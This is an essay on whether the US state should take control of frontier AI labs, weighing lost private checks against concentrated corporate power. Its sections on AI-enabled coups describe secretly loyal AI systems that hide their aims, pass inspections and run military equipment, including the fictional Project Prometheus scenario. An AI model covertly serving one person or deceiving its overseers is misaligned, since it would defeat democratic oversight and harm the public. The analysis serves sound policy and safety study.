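# Checks lost when frontier AI moves from competing firms into the state

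## State control of frontier AI and the objection to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a lab is an organization that trains them. In late 2026 the leading labs in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, which are all private companies or parts of one. China also has strong labs, and most of them are private, but the state supervises them much more closely. During 2026 American politicians, officials and writers began to argue openly about whether such companies should keep control of what they build.

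The argument has a military side because the same general abilities have civilian and military uses. A model that can find mistakes in a large body of code can help repair a bank's systems or break into a foreign ministry's. Anthropic thought its model Mythos was good enough at this to withhold it from general release, and offered it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, reports in early June 2026 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had also placed engineers inside the agency. Armed forces could also come to depend on such models for targeting, logistics and warning of attack. A more extreme possibility is decisive capability, meaning AI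 strong enough to let its holder overpower or outmaneuver everyone who lacks it. Much of the dispute is about what should happen if a lab develops it or looks likely to.

The case for a takeover rests on an old principle that nobody should hold decisive military power without public authority. Voters choose who commands an army, legislators fund it, and courts can hear complaints about it. A lab with decisive capability would hold comparable power without any of these checks. If it permitted one military use and refused another, executives whom voters cannot remove would in effect be setting defense policy. Even someone who distrusts the current president may still think that such power is safer in an office with elections and term limits than with a founder and a board.

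The objection is that a state takeover would give the strongest AI to the executive, the branch of government that already commands the armed forces and runs the agencies, and is headed in the United States by the president. A takeover would also remove several checks that exist while labs are private and compete. A check is another party's power to detect, refuse, delay or defeat a misuse of power. Rivals can match a lab's systems, so that no single holder dominates. Employees can leave or speak out, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. Investors can demand information or withhold money, and reporters can publish what they learn. On this view, these checks depend on private plurality, meaning several independently owned labs with similar capabilities.

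### Degrees of state control

Nationalization means the state taking ownership of a company or an industry. State control is a broader term for the power to decide what a lab builds and who may use it, whether or not the state owns the lab.

The mildest form of state control is a contract, in which a department buys access to a model and bargains over the terms as any large customer would. Anthropic put its model Claude into classified government systems on the conditions that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. But formally voluntary dealings can still involve considerable pressure. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing for frontier models and set up a voluntary 30-day channel through which labs give the government access before release. Yet The Cairo Review recounts that several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect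 early access and continuous consultation. The government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, over a reported way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify the restriction, but there was no settled procedure for deciding who was right.

Compulsion goes further, and American discussion of it usually centers on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and serve them ahead of other customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its need without seriously disrupting the civilian market. President Biden's 2023 order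 on AI used the Act less forcefully, to require developers of powerful models to hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Title I language does not plainly extend beyond priority service to making a company drop restrictions on what the government may do with its product.

Those conditions may not be tight in practice, since the president judges whether they hold. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes officials putting $42 million toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, based on a presidential finding that natural gas capacity is critical to defense. That money came under Title III, which covers subsidies, loans and purchases rather than orders to unwilling companies, but it shows how broadly "national defense" can be interpreted. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in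 April 2026 would confine Title I orders to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president declares the first two, so the bill would narrow the power less than it appears to.

Two limits on the Act are firmer. First, Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense records, so the government can use the Act to direct production but not to take ownership. Second, most of the Act's powers are temporary. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved their expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that this stopgap became law in early September. Without another extension, those powers will lapse then, as they did for some weeks in the autumn of 2025.

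An equity stake makes the state a part-owner of a company, as the Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel has done. The state's control depends on the rights that come with the stake. Shares without votes bring in money, while voting shares and board seats also give the state a say in what the company does. In a single project, one organization does all of a country's or alliance's frontier training. The United States has no such project for AI, but the idea is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Under full ownership, the state owns the whole company, as France did with major banks and industrial groups in the 1980s.

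| Degree of control | What the state gains | Example | Private brakes that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Use of a model on agreed conditions | Claude in classified US systems | All of them. A lab can refuse, although a rival may then supply what it withheld (substitution). |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Priority over other customers; in 2023, information | Biden's 2023 order on AI | Rivals, investors, the press and employees' freedom to quit. The lab loses its right to decline the order. |
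| Equity stake | A share of profits and perhaps votes | The US stake in Intel | Employees and the press. Other investors weaken as the state's votes grow; rivals weaken if the state owns part of each. |
| Single project | One place from which to direct all frontier training | The Manhattan Project; none yet for AI | Few. No domestic rival remains, staff have no other frontier lab at home to join, and secrecy hampers the press. Investors remain only if a company runs the project. |
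| Full ownership | Every decision an owner can make | French nationalizations of the 1980s | Employees can resign and reporters can dig, within secrecy law. Private investors go. Rivals remain only if the state leaves some labs alone. |

The rows are not strictly ordered, because who owns the labs and how many there are can vary separately. A private company could run a single project under government direction. A state could also own one lab and leave the rest alone. The columnist Ezra Klein has proposed a "public option," a government-developed model that would compete with private ones, adding a competitor without removing any. A single project removes both rivals and outside employers, whoever owns it. Secrecy also matters independently. It is an offense to disclose classified information without authorization, and a lab can accumulate a lot of it under an ordinary contract, long before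 anyone proposes buying the company.

China can steer its AI labs without owning them, through registration rules, procurement, data law and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that it therefore has less need to seize them. Seizure might also drive away the researchers who make the labs valuable. The same analysis predicts that the United States will escalate in stages, from reporting requirements to conditions on release to classified development work, with a formal takeover reserved for a crisis. Some writers call this path "soft nationalization," but others use the phrase for equity stakes, so people who say they oppose it may be opposing different things.

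### The proposals of 2026

State control of frontier AI became a public question in February 2026, when the Pentagon talked about using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic, which had refused to lift its conditions on military use. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn later mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

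On June 5 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Much of the idea had come from OpenAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund" seeded with donated shares. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic was not in talks. A month later BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent. A stake of that size would not give the government voting control. The more common worry is that the government would be writing rules for a company whose profits it shares, and that regulators may treat a lab less favorably if it declines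 to offer shares.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The federal government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board, which would let it block decisions that harm the public. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the holdings, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 precedent for a tax paid in something other than money, in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The state used the shells to reseed the oyster beds of the Chesapeake.

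Sanders's plan is hard to classify by how much private ownership it leaves. Half of each company would stay in private hands, and the labs would keep competing for customers. But they would all have the same largest shareholder, so they would no longer be independently owned, as private plurality requires. Whether the president could direct them would depend on how well the commission resisted White House pressure. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) endorses the plan's two goals, democratic control and a public share of the gains, but argues for a different remedy.

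The most sweeping call for nationalization came from the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), whose *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on October 30, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few "oligarchs." Ackerman objected in part to a draft bill from Anthropic that, by Ackerman's account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Some readers, thinking of France's payments to former owners, took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman (2026) replied on November 2, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get nothing, that this was "a sovereignty question," and that the government could use the Defense Production Act. The Act is poorly suited to confiscation because Congress dropped its requisition power in 1953. A president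 could use it to order work from a lab but would need some other authority to take the lab from its owners. Taking it without payment would also run into the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

Ackerman also wants to stop the industry from "embedding itself within the Security State," which is in tension with transferring the labs to the government that runs the security agencies. The column is addressed to a future American left, so perhaps a different government would take over the labs. But its legal powers over them would pass to whoever won the following election.

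Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank, rejects every version of state control. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer divides the proposals into "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. Thierer argues that both replace the trial and error of markets with political decisions, and that state control of communications technology has historically harmed competition, innovation and free speech. Thierer would rely instead on broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. Mike Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, attacks the administration's stakes as hypocritical for a party that campaigns against socialism.

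Most of this opposition is about efficiency. The economist Jeremy Nighohossian argues in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that a government lab would be slow, expensive and beholden to whichever legislator wanted the data center. Those may be good reasons to expect a state project to fail, but they don't address the danger of a successful one, which should worry anybody concerned about concentrated power. Nighohossian mentions that concern only in passing, remarking that Trump's second term has shown how much influence a president can have across the government, and that a government-run AI "would be no different."

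## The argument that state control merges military and AI power

The argument against a takeover on grounds of power, rather than efficiency, is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. Frontier AI may become a decisive capability.
2. Armed force and frontier AI now have different holders. The executive commands the armed forces, and private companies train the models.
3. State control would put both under one executive.
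4. The private brakes (rivals, employees, investors and the press) depend on the separation between the two.
5. The state's own checks, such as courts, legislatures and elections, would not replace those brakes.

If all five are true, the argument goes, a takeover raises the risk that someone will misuse the combined power.

The list covers only the danger a state takeover would add. A takeover would also take frontier AI away from company heads, who might misuse it themselves. So the conclusion holds only if a takeover would add more danger than it removes.

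### Would one executive really hold both?

Skeptics of decisive capability usually argue that nuclear weapons would prevent it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what superintelligence would have to do to give one state a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase that state's military strength very rapidly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it finished. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that an enemy could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Some experts doubt that it could do this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to hunt down submarines and mobile missile launchers, and that even superintelligence would struggle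 to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

Nuclear deterrence is a good objection to the claim that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world, but it matters much less for the danger at home. A nuclear submarine fleet deters foreign governments, but it doesn't protect a legislature from the president who commands it. Someone trying to take over their own country has to overcome domestic opponents, who have no nuclear weapons. So AI far too weak to defeat China could still be decisive inside the United States.

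Katzke and Futerman also argue that an advantage over other states carries over to domestic politics. If an AI system could defeat foreign militaries, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, whether they ran a company, a project or part of the security establishment. Democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that AI will be decisive, but take that assumption from people who want to race China to superintelligence and show that it counts against racing. It also counts against some arguments for a takeover, since people who want the state to seize the labs because AI may become decisive can't dismiss the domestic danger by denying that possibility.

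Armed force and AI are already not fully separate, as Anthropic's work inside the NSA shows. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, said that a determined government could gain a lot of control over how labs' systems are used, because it has a monopoly on force and a large security apparatus. A few companies might struggle to refuse if the executive demanded models without safeguards.

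Still, being able to demand something from a private lab is weaker than already having it. The lab decides what to train, holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and is the first to learn what a new model can do. Davidson points out that a company has its own best systems by default, while a president would have to intervene quite heavily in their development to keep them from everyone else. That would take time, and opponents could notice. Private ownership therefore does separate military and AI power, but only to a degree.

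Perhaps the best objection to the premise about one executive is that a state can divide authority among different people. Congress could place the labs under an independent commission, as Bernie Sanders's bill would, or several governments could share control. The president would then command the armed forces while somebody else directed the labs.

The premise that state control merges military and AI power is strongest for a single project inside a government department. It is weaker for an independent commission, though a commission might give way to White House pressure, and weaker still for a non-voting government stake. It is false for an ordinary contract, under which the lab can refuse. Military reasons for a takeover also tend to favor executive control, since the executive's agencies run the classified work and would be the main military users.

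### What a single project would take away

The remaining premises are about the checks that a takeover removes and whether anything could replace them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered an extreme case in which one project does all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They found three ways in which power would become more concentrated.

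The most obvious check lost is competition between projects. A single project would hold resources now divided among several labs, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also face less pressure to show that its systems serve society rather than the people who built them, because customers who distrusted it could not switch to another lab, as they can today.

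The public would probably also get less access to advanced AI. Competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and a single project would lack that incentive. Access affects the balance of power because future systems could greatly increase what people can do, leaving anyone without them at a serious disadvantage. But competition doesn't guarantee access to the most dangerous abilities, since Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release even though it had plenty of rivals.

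Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single project to become more closely integrated with the government. Senior officials have limited time, and there is only one president, so several labs have to share attention that a single project would get in full. The project would also gain resources unrelated to AI, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

A government could try to avoid these problems by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, publishing the project's risk analyses, or barring the project from lobbying politicians and investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival," and therefore easier to reverse. A private lab that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to a rival, even if nobody enforces a rule against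 it. A monopoly has no rivals, so if it shares its model only because it was told to, it stops when someone with authority changes the instruction.

This reply is probably the best support for the premise that the state's checks would not replace the private ones. It slightly overstates the contrast, because competition among private labs also depends on policy, including antitrust law and property rights. But a president who wants to shut down a rival lab has to act against a company with its own lawyers, customers and money, while ending a sharing program inside a state project might require only a memo.

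Hadshar and Davidson nevertheless conclude only that centralization is "probably net bad," and they call this judgment very uncertain. They oppose it because it would concentrate power, and their other considerations are mixed. A single project would reduce racing between Western labs, which can lead them to neglect safety, though regulation might partly do the same. Spies would probably find a single project harder to break into, but they would also try harder. Pooling computing power might extend the American lead over China, or centralizing might prompt China to centralize and speed up too.

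The conclusion also depends on how bad one thinks the other dangers are. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. They accept that this danger, or the spread of world-ending technology, could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They also think the number of projects matters much less than how well they are run, so a well-designed single project could be better than several badly regulated ones.

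A state takeover would remove little competition if the market were going to leave only one lab anyway. Hadshar and Davidson doubt it will. Rising training costs should reduce the number of labs, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two labs could split the revenue and both cover their costs, so a second would have a reason to enter. Hadshar and Davidson are more concerned that one lab might automate its own research and pull far ahead, although they think outside oversight and compulsory sharing of models could prevent this.

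### Why rulers have needed other people

The people who carry out a ruler's orders can refuse them, and this check on power doesn't depend on rival labs or courts. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. All of them hold a little power, which they can use by resigning, leaking, striking or working slowly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how AI might end a ruler's dependence on these people.

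In the podcast interview, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where a military government faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Davidson also drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups in terms of what soldiers expect each other to do. Soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side, so plotters seize radio stations and government buildings to persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded. A minority of the armed forces can win this way even if most soldiers would prefer the old government. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

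Elected leaders have had more success with what political scientists call an executive coup, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits on their own power. Davidson regards Venezuela as the clearest case. But the leader still needs a broad coalition and has to give its members a plausible justification for each step.

AI that could replace soldiers and officials would weaken all of these restraints. Davidson and colleagues describe a head of state who insists, as commander in chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. The armed forces are rushing to deploy the robots because a rival power is doing the same, and nobody settles whether the robots should obey the law or the president when the two conflict. Some robots will then obey illegal orders. In the civil service, obedient AI systems could replace officials who might have objected to surveillance or selective prosecutions.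 Strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Even the ruler's allies would become dispensable, so they would have less influence over what happened after the coup.

This could happen well before full automation. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the interview, Davidson suggested that it might be enough for 10 percent of military AI systems to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers who are unsure what to do can at least talk to each other and change their minds.

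A president could do this without the state owning a lab, by buying obedient systems from private suppliers. Davidson isn't confident that American law as written would rule out a robot army loyal to the president, although such an army would go against the Constitution's evident purpose. But under private ownership, the president first has to find a company willing to build these systems. One lab's refusal may achieve little if another accepts, but in a single state project there would be no outside company that could refuse.

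Unlike this kind of obedience, a secret loyalty would be hidden. Davidson and colleagues use the term for an AI system that appears to serve an institution but covertly works for someone else. They think the head of a lab is most likely to create one. The head would first replace human researchers with AI systems that follow the head's instructions, so that few people could see what was happening. Those systems would then train the next generation of models to be secretly loyal, and each generation would do the same to the next. Some of these later models might eventually run military equipment. An inspection at the point of sale could come too late, because the models would already have learned how to pass it.

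When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, researchers had already trained models that hid their true aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues worried that people looking for secret loyalties might have weaker AI than the lab they were inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data. They did not claim that secret loyalties would always be harder to detect than to create.

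Exclusive access means that a few people can use much stronger AI than everybody else, especially for designing weapons, hacking, persuasion or planning. It can arise when one lab is far ahead of the others, or within a lab if its leaders cite security to keep the best models to themselves and automation leaves few other employees with a reason to use them. Someone with exclusive access could look for ways around the law, break into military systems, or work out how to plant secret loyalties without getting caught. Opponents with similar AI could find the same weaknesses and fix them.

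A takeover could therefore make exclusive access more likely, because it would leave fewer labs with similar models, and secrecy rules would give leaders a respectable reason to keep the best models from their own staff.

### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues combine all these dangers in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which puts all frontier AI development and computing power under one authority and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use recommends making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

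The armed forces test the systems rigorously but find no backdoors, because no outside organization has AI good enough to detect them. Soon the military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares a new government.

In this story the president is the victim, not the villain the numbered argument would lead one to expect. Military and AI power merge under the executive, and then Reeves steals that power. Reeves holds no elected office and has no formal command over the armed forces, but controls the development of every system they rely on. The premise that state control puts both kinds of power "under one executive" is therefore too narrow. A better premise is that state control can put both within reach of one small group,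 which may or may not include the president.

Four other scenarios by the same authors show how much the details can vary:

| Who develops the frontier AI | Who seizes power | How |
|---|---|---|
| A government that has centralized development | The president | The president keeps exclusive hacking tools, disables some of the military's AI systems and takes control of the rest. |
| A new government agency | The head of state | AI helps the ruling party win landslides, watch opponents and stage a cyberattack that justifies emergency powers. |
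| A private company | The chief executive | Robot factories switch to making small armed drones when the government tries to break up the company. |
| Several outside suppliers, one of them clearly ahead | Senior military officers | The officers hack the military's AI adviser, which tells all personnel that the coup has already succeeded. |

Three of the five stories, including the one about Prometheus, begin with the government centralizing AI. That count is weak evidence of how likely each route is, because the authors invented the stories to illustrate particular dangers. In each story, somebody has much better AI than the people who might have stopped them. Reeves could have done much the same at a private lab with an equally large lead. But a private lab would first have had to persuade the armed forces to buy everything from it, while Prometheus was their only possible supplier from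 the start.

Reeves also begins with the fairly sympathetic aim of keeping dangerous technology away from the military. Critics of a single project have compared it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they need the cooperation of others who can push back, and someone with overwhelming power no longer needs that cooperation. A single project would also attract people who want power for its own sake. Even if its leaders were kind, everyone else would live at their mercy. Having several projects would reduce the problem, although a small number of them might still collude.

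### The danger from company heads

The comparison that the five premises leave out is hard to make, because private labs are dangerous too. Davidson and colleagues think that a sole project would make coups much more likely, but they also see a serious risk when several companies have similar capabilities. Concern about company heads crosses party lines. According to Fortune (2026), episodes of the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon's *War Room* have attacked the concentration of enormous power in a handful of unelected technologists. From a different political direction, Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI founded both companies, and argue that market incentives then co-opted them. (This Sanders is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.)

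In the interview, Davidson compared the president's route to power with the company head's. A president can act openly, claiming legal authority at each step, and doesn't need to hide anything inside a model. A company head already has the best AI but has to keep any disloyalty secret, possibly for years. If someone kept a copy of the weights, a new test could expose the plot long afterward. The company's systems would also have to get past military reviewers and then influence hundreds of specialized weapons and networks that other firms helped build. Davidson saw considerations on both sides and didn't say which route was more likely.

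When asked, Davidson suggested about a 10 percent overall chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States and called the number "very made up." It came from imagining two necessary steps, each with a roughly 40 percent chance, which multiply to 16 percent. Davidson then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from either the labs or the executive. The estimate doesn't separate the two, so it can't show whether a state takeover of the labs would raise or lower the total.

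Davidson thought that very little restrains the labs at present and that no explicit rules prevent the executive from demanding models without safeguards. Davidson therefore thought that a single project carefully designed to resist coups could be safer than the status quo, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who also works with Forethought, goes further toward state control. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he tentatively favors a project overseen by a coalition of democratic governments. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions would require a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. He expects such a project to leave more time for managing misalignment than private competition would. The note also lists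 the project's drawbacks compared with regulated private companies, including less innovation and the concentration and abuse of power.

A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), gives more of the reasoning. It considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. A private company would be the least likely to become that powerful, because its own government has far more force, can monitor its work and can intervene. A government's own project has no similar restraint, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

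Forethought doesn't take this as a reason to favor private labs, because it is concerned about what would happen if a company did get that far. Nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, whereas democracies have at least some experience of controlling it. A company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or, at best, to its largest shareholders. Forethought also expects that a government would eventually take over a private project, probably in haste and without allies. It concludes only that the possibility of a world government makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, and leaves the overall judgment open.

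Both notes call for involving several governments, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Forethought studied the multilateral project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal. MacAskill therefore shares the fear of a single government holding both an army and the strongest AI, but he would address it by adding governments rather than keeping the labs private. The main American proposals of 2026 would add no governments, so this argument gives them little support.

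## Private ownership as a counterweight to the state in political thought

The claim that private labs restrain the state is a special case of a much older one, that people are safer when the government doesn't hold all the power. People who make this claim tend to treat three different arguments as one. The American founder James Madison wrote about the branches of a government, the free-market economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman about private property, and John Kenneth Galbraith about big buyers and sellers keeping each other in line. None of them had in mind a company whose product might itself be a means of force.

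### Madison on the branches of government

In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 to win New York's support for the proposed Constitution, Madison considered how to stop one branch of government from absorbing the others. He thought each branch needed a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the other branches' members or setting their pay. The people in each branch also needed legal means of resisting encroachment and personal motives for using them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He argued that dividing power between the states and the national government would add a second layer of protection.

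Madison wrote that people use rival interests to make up for the lack of better motives in private as well as public affairs, and he expected a large country with many interests and religious sects to be safer than a small one. But he was not writing about companies, and he expected this variety to protect minorities from an oppressive majority. He also considered the legislature the strongest branch and worried that the executive would be too weak, which is roughly the opposite of the worry about a president who controls a frontier lab.

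A lab has a motive to resist the government, since it wants to keep its customers and its independence, but it has weaker legal means than Congress or the courts. Congress can refuse to fund a program, and a judge can block an order. A lab has only the rights of any other business, such as the right to enforce a contract or sue over a seizure, and it needs the courts to uphold them. Much of the private check's strength therefore depends on the public checks, and it would be weakest under a president who ignored judges, when people would need it most.

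Supporters of a takeover can also cite Madison. He argued that a government must first be able to control the governed, and then must be made to control itself. A government could not meet the first requirement if a private company had decisive capability. Madison also warned against relying on a hereditary or self-appointed authority to protect minorities, because a power independent of society might turn on everyone. A founder-run lab with the capability of an army closely fits that description. Madison's reasoning therefore supports public control of such a lab, with authority split among people who have reasons to resist each other, rather than leaving the lab alone or handing it to the president.

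*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends the scheme beyond government. It counts the people, the state, enterprises and some advanced AI systems as four societal actors, and proposes institutions that let each check the others. It includes AI systems because of what they do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, and does not claim they are conscious. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy and leaves authoritarian states for a separate inquiry. That restriction also seems right for private plurality, since it depends so much on courts.

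### Hayek and Friedman on divided property

The idea that private wealth itself limits political power comes from a different tradition. In *The Road to Serfdom*, written during the Second World War, Hayek opposed proposals for a centrally planned economy. He argued that private ownership limits power by letting people go elsewhere. If one supplier refuses us, we can ask another, but in Hayek's view an authority that ran the whole economy would be the most powerful monopolist imaginable. It could decide what people got and on what terms, and discriminate between them as it liked.

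Hayek concluded from this that moving all property to the state creates a power that nobody had before, in addition to transferring existing power. Suppose there are four frontier labs. Any of them can turn away a customer, but none can shut that customer out of frontier AI unless one owner acquires all four. This is a good reason to care about the number of independent owners. It is equally a reason to oppose a private merger of the four labs, and it applies much less to a state that buys one lab and leaves the other three alone.

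On this account, state ownership is worse than private monopoly because the state also has police. *The Road to Serfdom* argues that a multimillionaire neighbor, who may also be one's employer, has far less power over one's life than the lowliest official who wields the state's coercive power. This argument depends on the millionaire having no coercive power. A private owner of decisive AI capability would have it, so Hayek's reason for fearing the official would apply to that owner too.

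Hayek also argued against trusting public power just because voters confer it, since it is "not the source but the limitation of power" that keeps power from being arbitrary. An election decides who directs a state AI project, but it does not by itself limit what that person may do with the project. The same standard counts against the labs, whose power has no democratic source and, so far, few legal limits.

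Hayek accepted more public control of monopolies than many of his admirers do. He wrote that a state that lets enormous concentrations of power grow up "cannot afford to let this power rest entirely in private control." Where monopoly was unavoidable, he preferred strictly regulated private ownership, even if it meant some inefficiency. He argued that a private monopoly rarely lasts long and can rarely ignore potential competitors. The government protects a state monopoly from both competition and criticism, because correcting an abuse by its own company would mean admitting responsibility for it.

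The book contains two exceptions that a supporter of nationalization could use. In the first, Hayek allowed that state ownership might well be the best way to control a monopoly in a single industry. He objected mainly to putting many industries, such as railways, gas and electricity, under one owner. Frontier AI is one industry, but if AI systems end up doing much of the work in every other industry, whoever owns them will control something close to the whole economy. The exception would therefore cover AI only while it remained fairly unimportant.

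The other exception is for war and other temporary disasters, when a free society may subordinate almost everything to one purpose. Advocates of a takeover usually imagine such an emergency. But Hayek was uneasy about the aftermath, and predicted that some officials who had "tasted the powers of coercive control" in wartime would struggle to return to humbler roles.

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) separated Hayek's idea from Madison's. The first principle is to limit what government does, so that the private sector can check it. The second is to disperse whatever power government keeps, preferably to the county rather than the state and to the state rather than Washington. Friedman thought that residents' ability to move to another town if they disliked local policies restrained officials, even if few people moved. A frontier project split among several public agencies would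 satisfy the second principle but violate the first.

Friedman's best-known example is the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947 the film studios refused to employ writers and others suspected of communist ties. Some of the writers kept selling scripts under false names, and one of them, Dalton Trumbo, won an Academy Award in 1957 as "Robert Rich." Keeping to the blacklist cost producers money because it denied them good scripts, so some broke it. Friedman doubted that the writers would have found any work if the government had owned the studios.

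The example supports a narrower claim than the one Friedman used it to make. Private studios ran the blacklist themselves, under pressure from Congress, and the presence of many studios did not prevent it or end it quickly. Many people on the list lost their careers. But private ownership did leave a way around the ban for those whose work was valuable enough and who could do it under another name.

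The profit motive that led a producer to secretly buy Trumbo's script can also lead a lab to sell the armed forces a surveillance system that its rival has declined to supply. In both cases one firm substitutes for another that refused, but the refusal to hire Trumbo was unjust, while the rival lab's refusal may have been entirely justified. Friedman's mechanism therefore helps dissidents find work, but it also makes a lab's refusal less likely to keep such a system from the armed forces.

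### Galbraith on customers, suppliers and unions

In *American Capitalism* (1952), in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith argued that large firms were restrained by the strength of their suppliers and customers, which he called countervailing power. He observed that economists had always looked for restraint on the same side of the market, where a textile manufacturer who charged too much would lose customers to another. But by the middle of the twentieth century, a few large firms dominated many American industries and had an unspoken convention against undercutting each other. People sometimes cite Galbraith for nearly the reverse of his argument, the view that big rivals keep each other honest.

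The labor market was the clearest case. As late as the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked 12-hour days and 72-hour weeks, with 24 hours straight every two weeks when the shifts changed. Galbraith thought the steel companies' own power brought the steelworkers' union into being, since it gave workers a reason to organize and large profits to claim a share of. The big retail chains similarly countered the power of manufacturers. They could concentrate their orders on one supplier in return for a lower price, keep suppliers guessing about future orders, or as a last resort make the goods themselves.

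For a frontier lab, the counterparts would be chipmakers, cloud companies, large customers and organized staff. Hirschman's account of exit and voice also covers employees who act individually. The armed forces could also be a powerful customer and could use the retailers' tactics. A government-developed model of the kind Ezra Klein proposed would give the state its own source of supply, as Sears had, which it could use to bargain with the labs without owning them.

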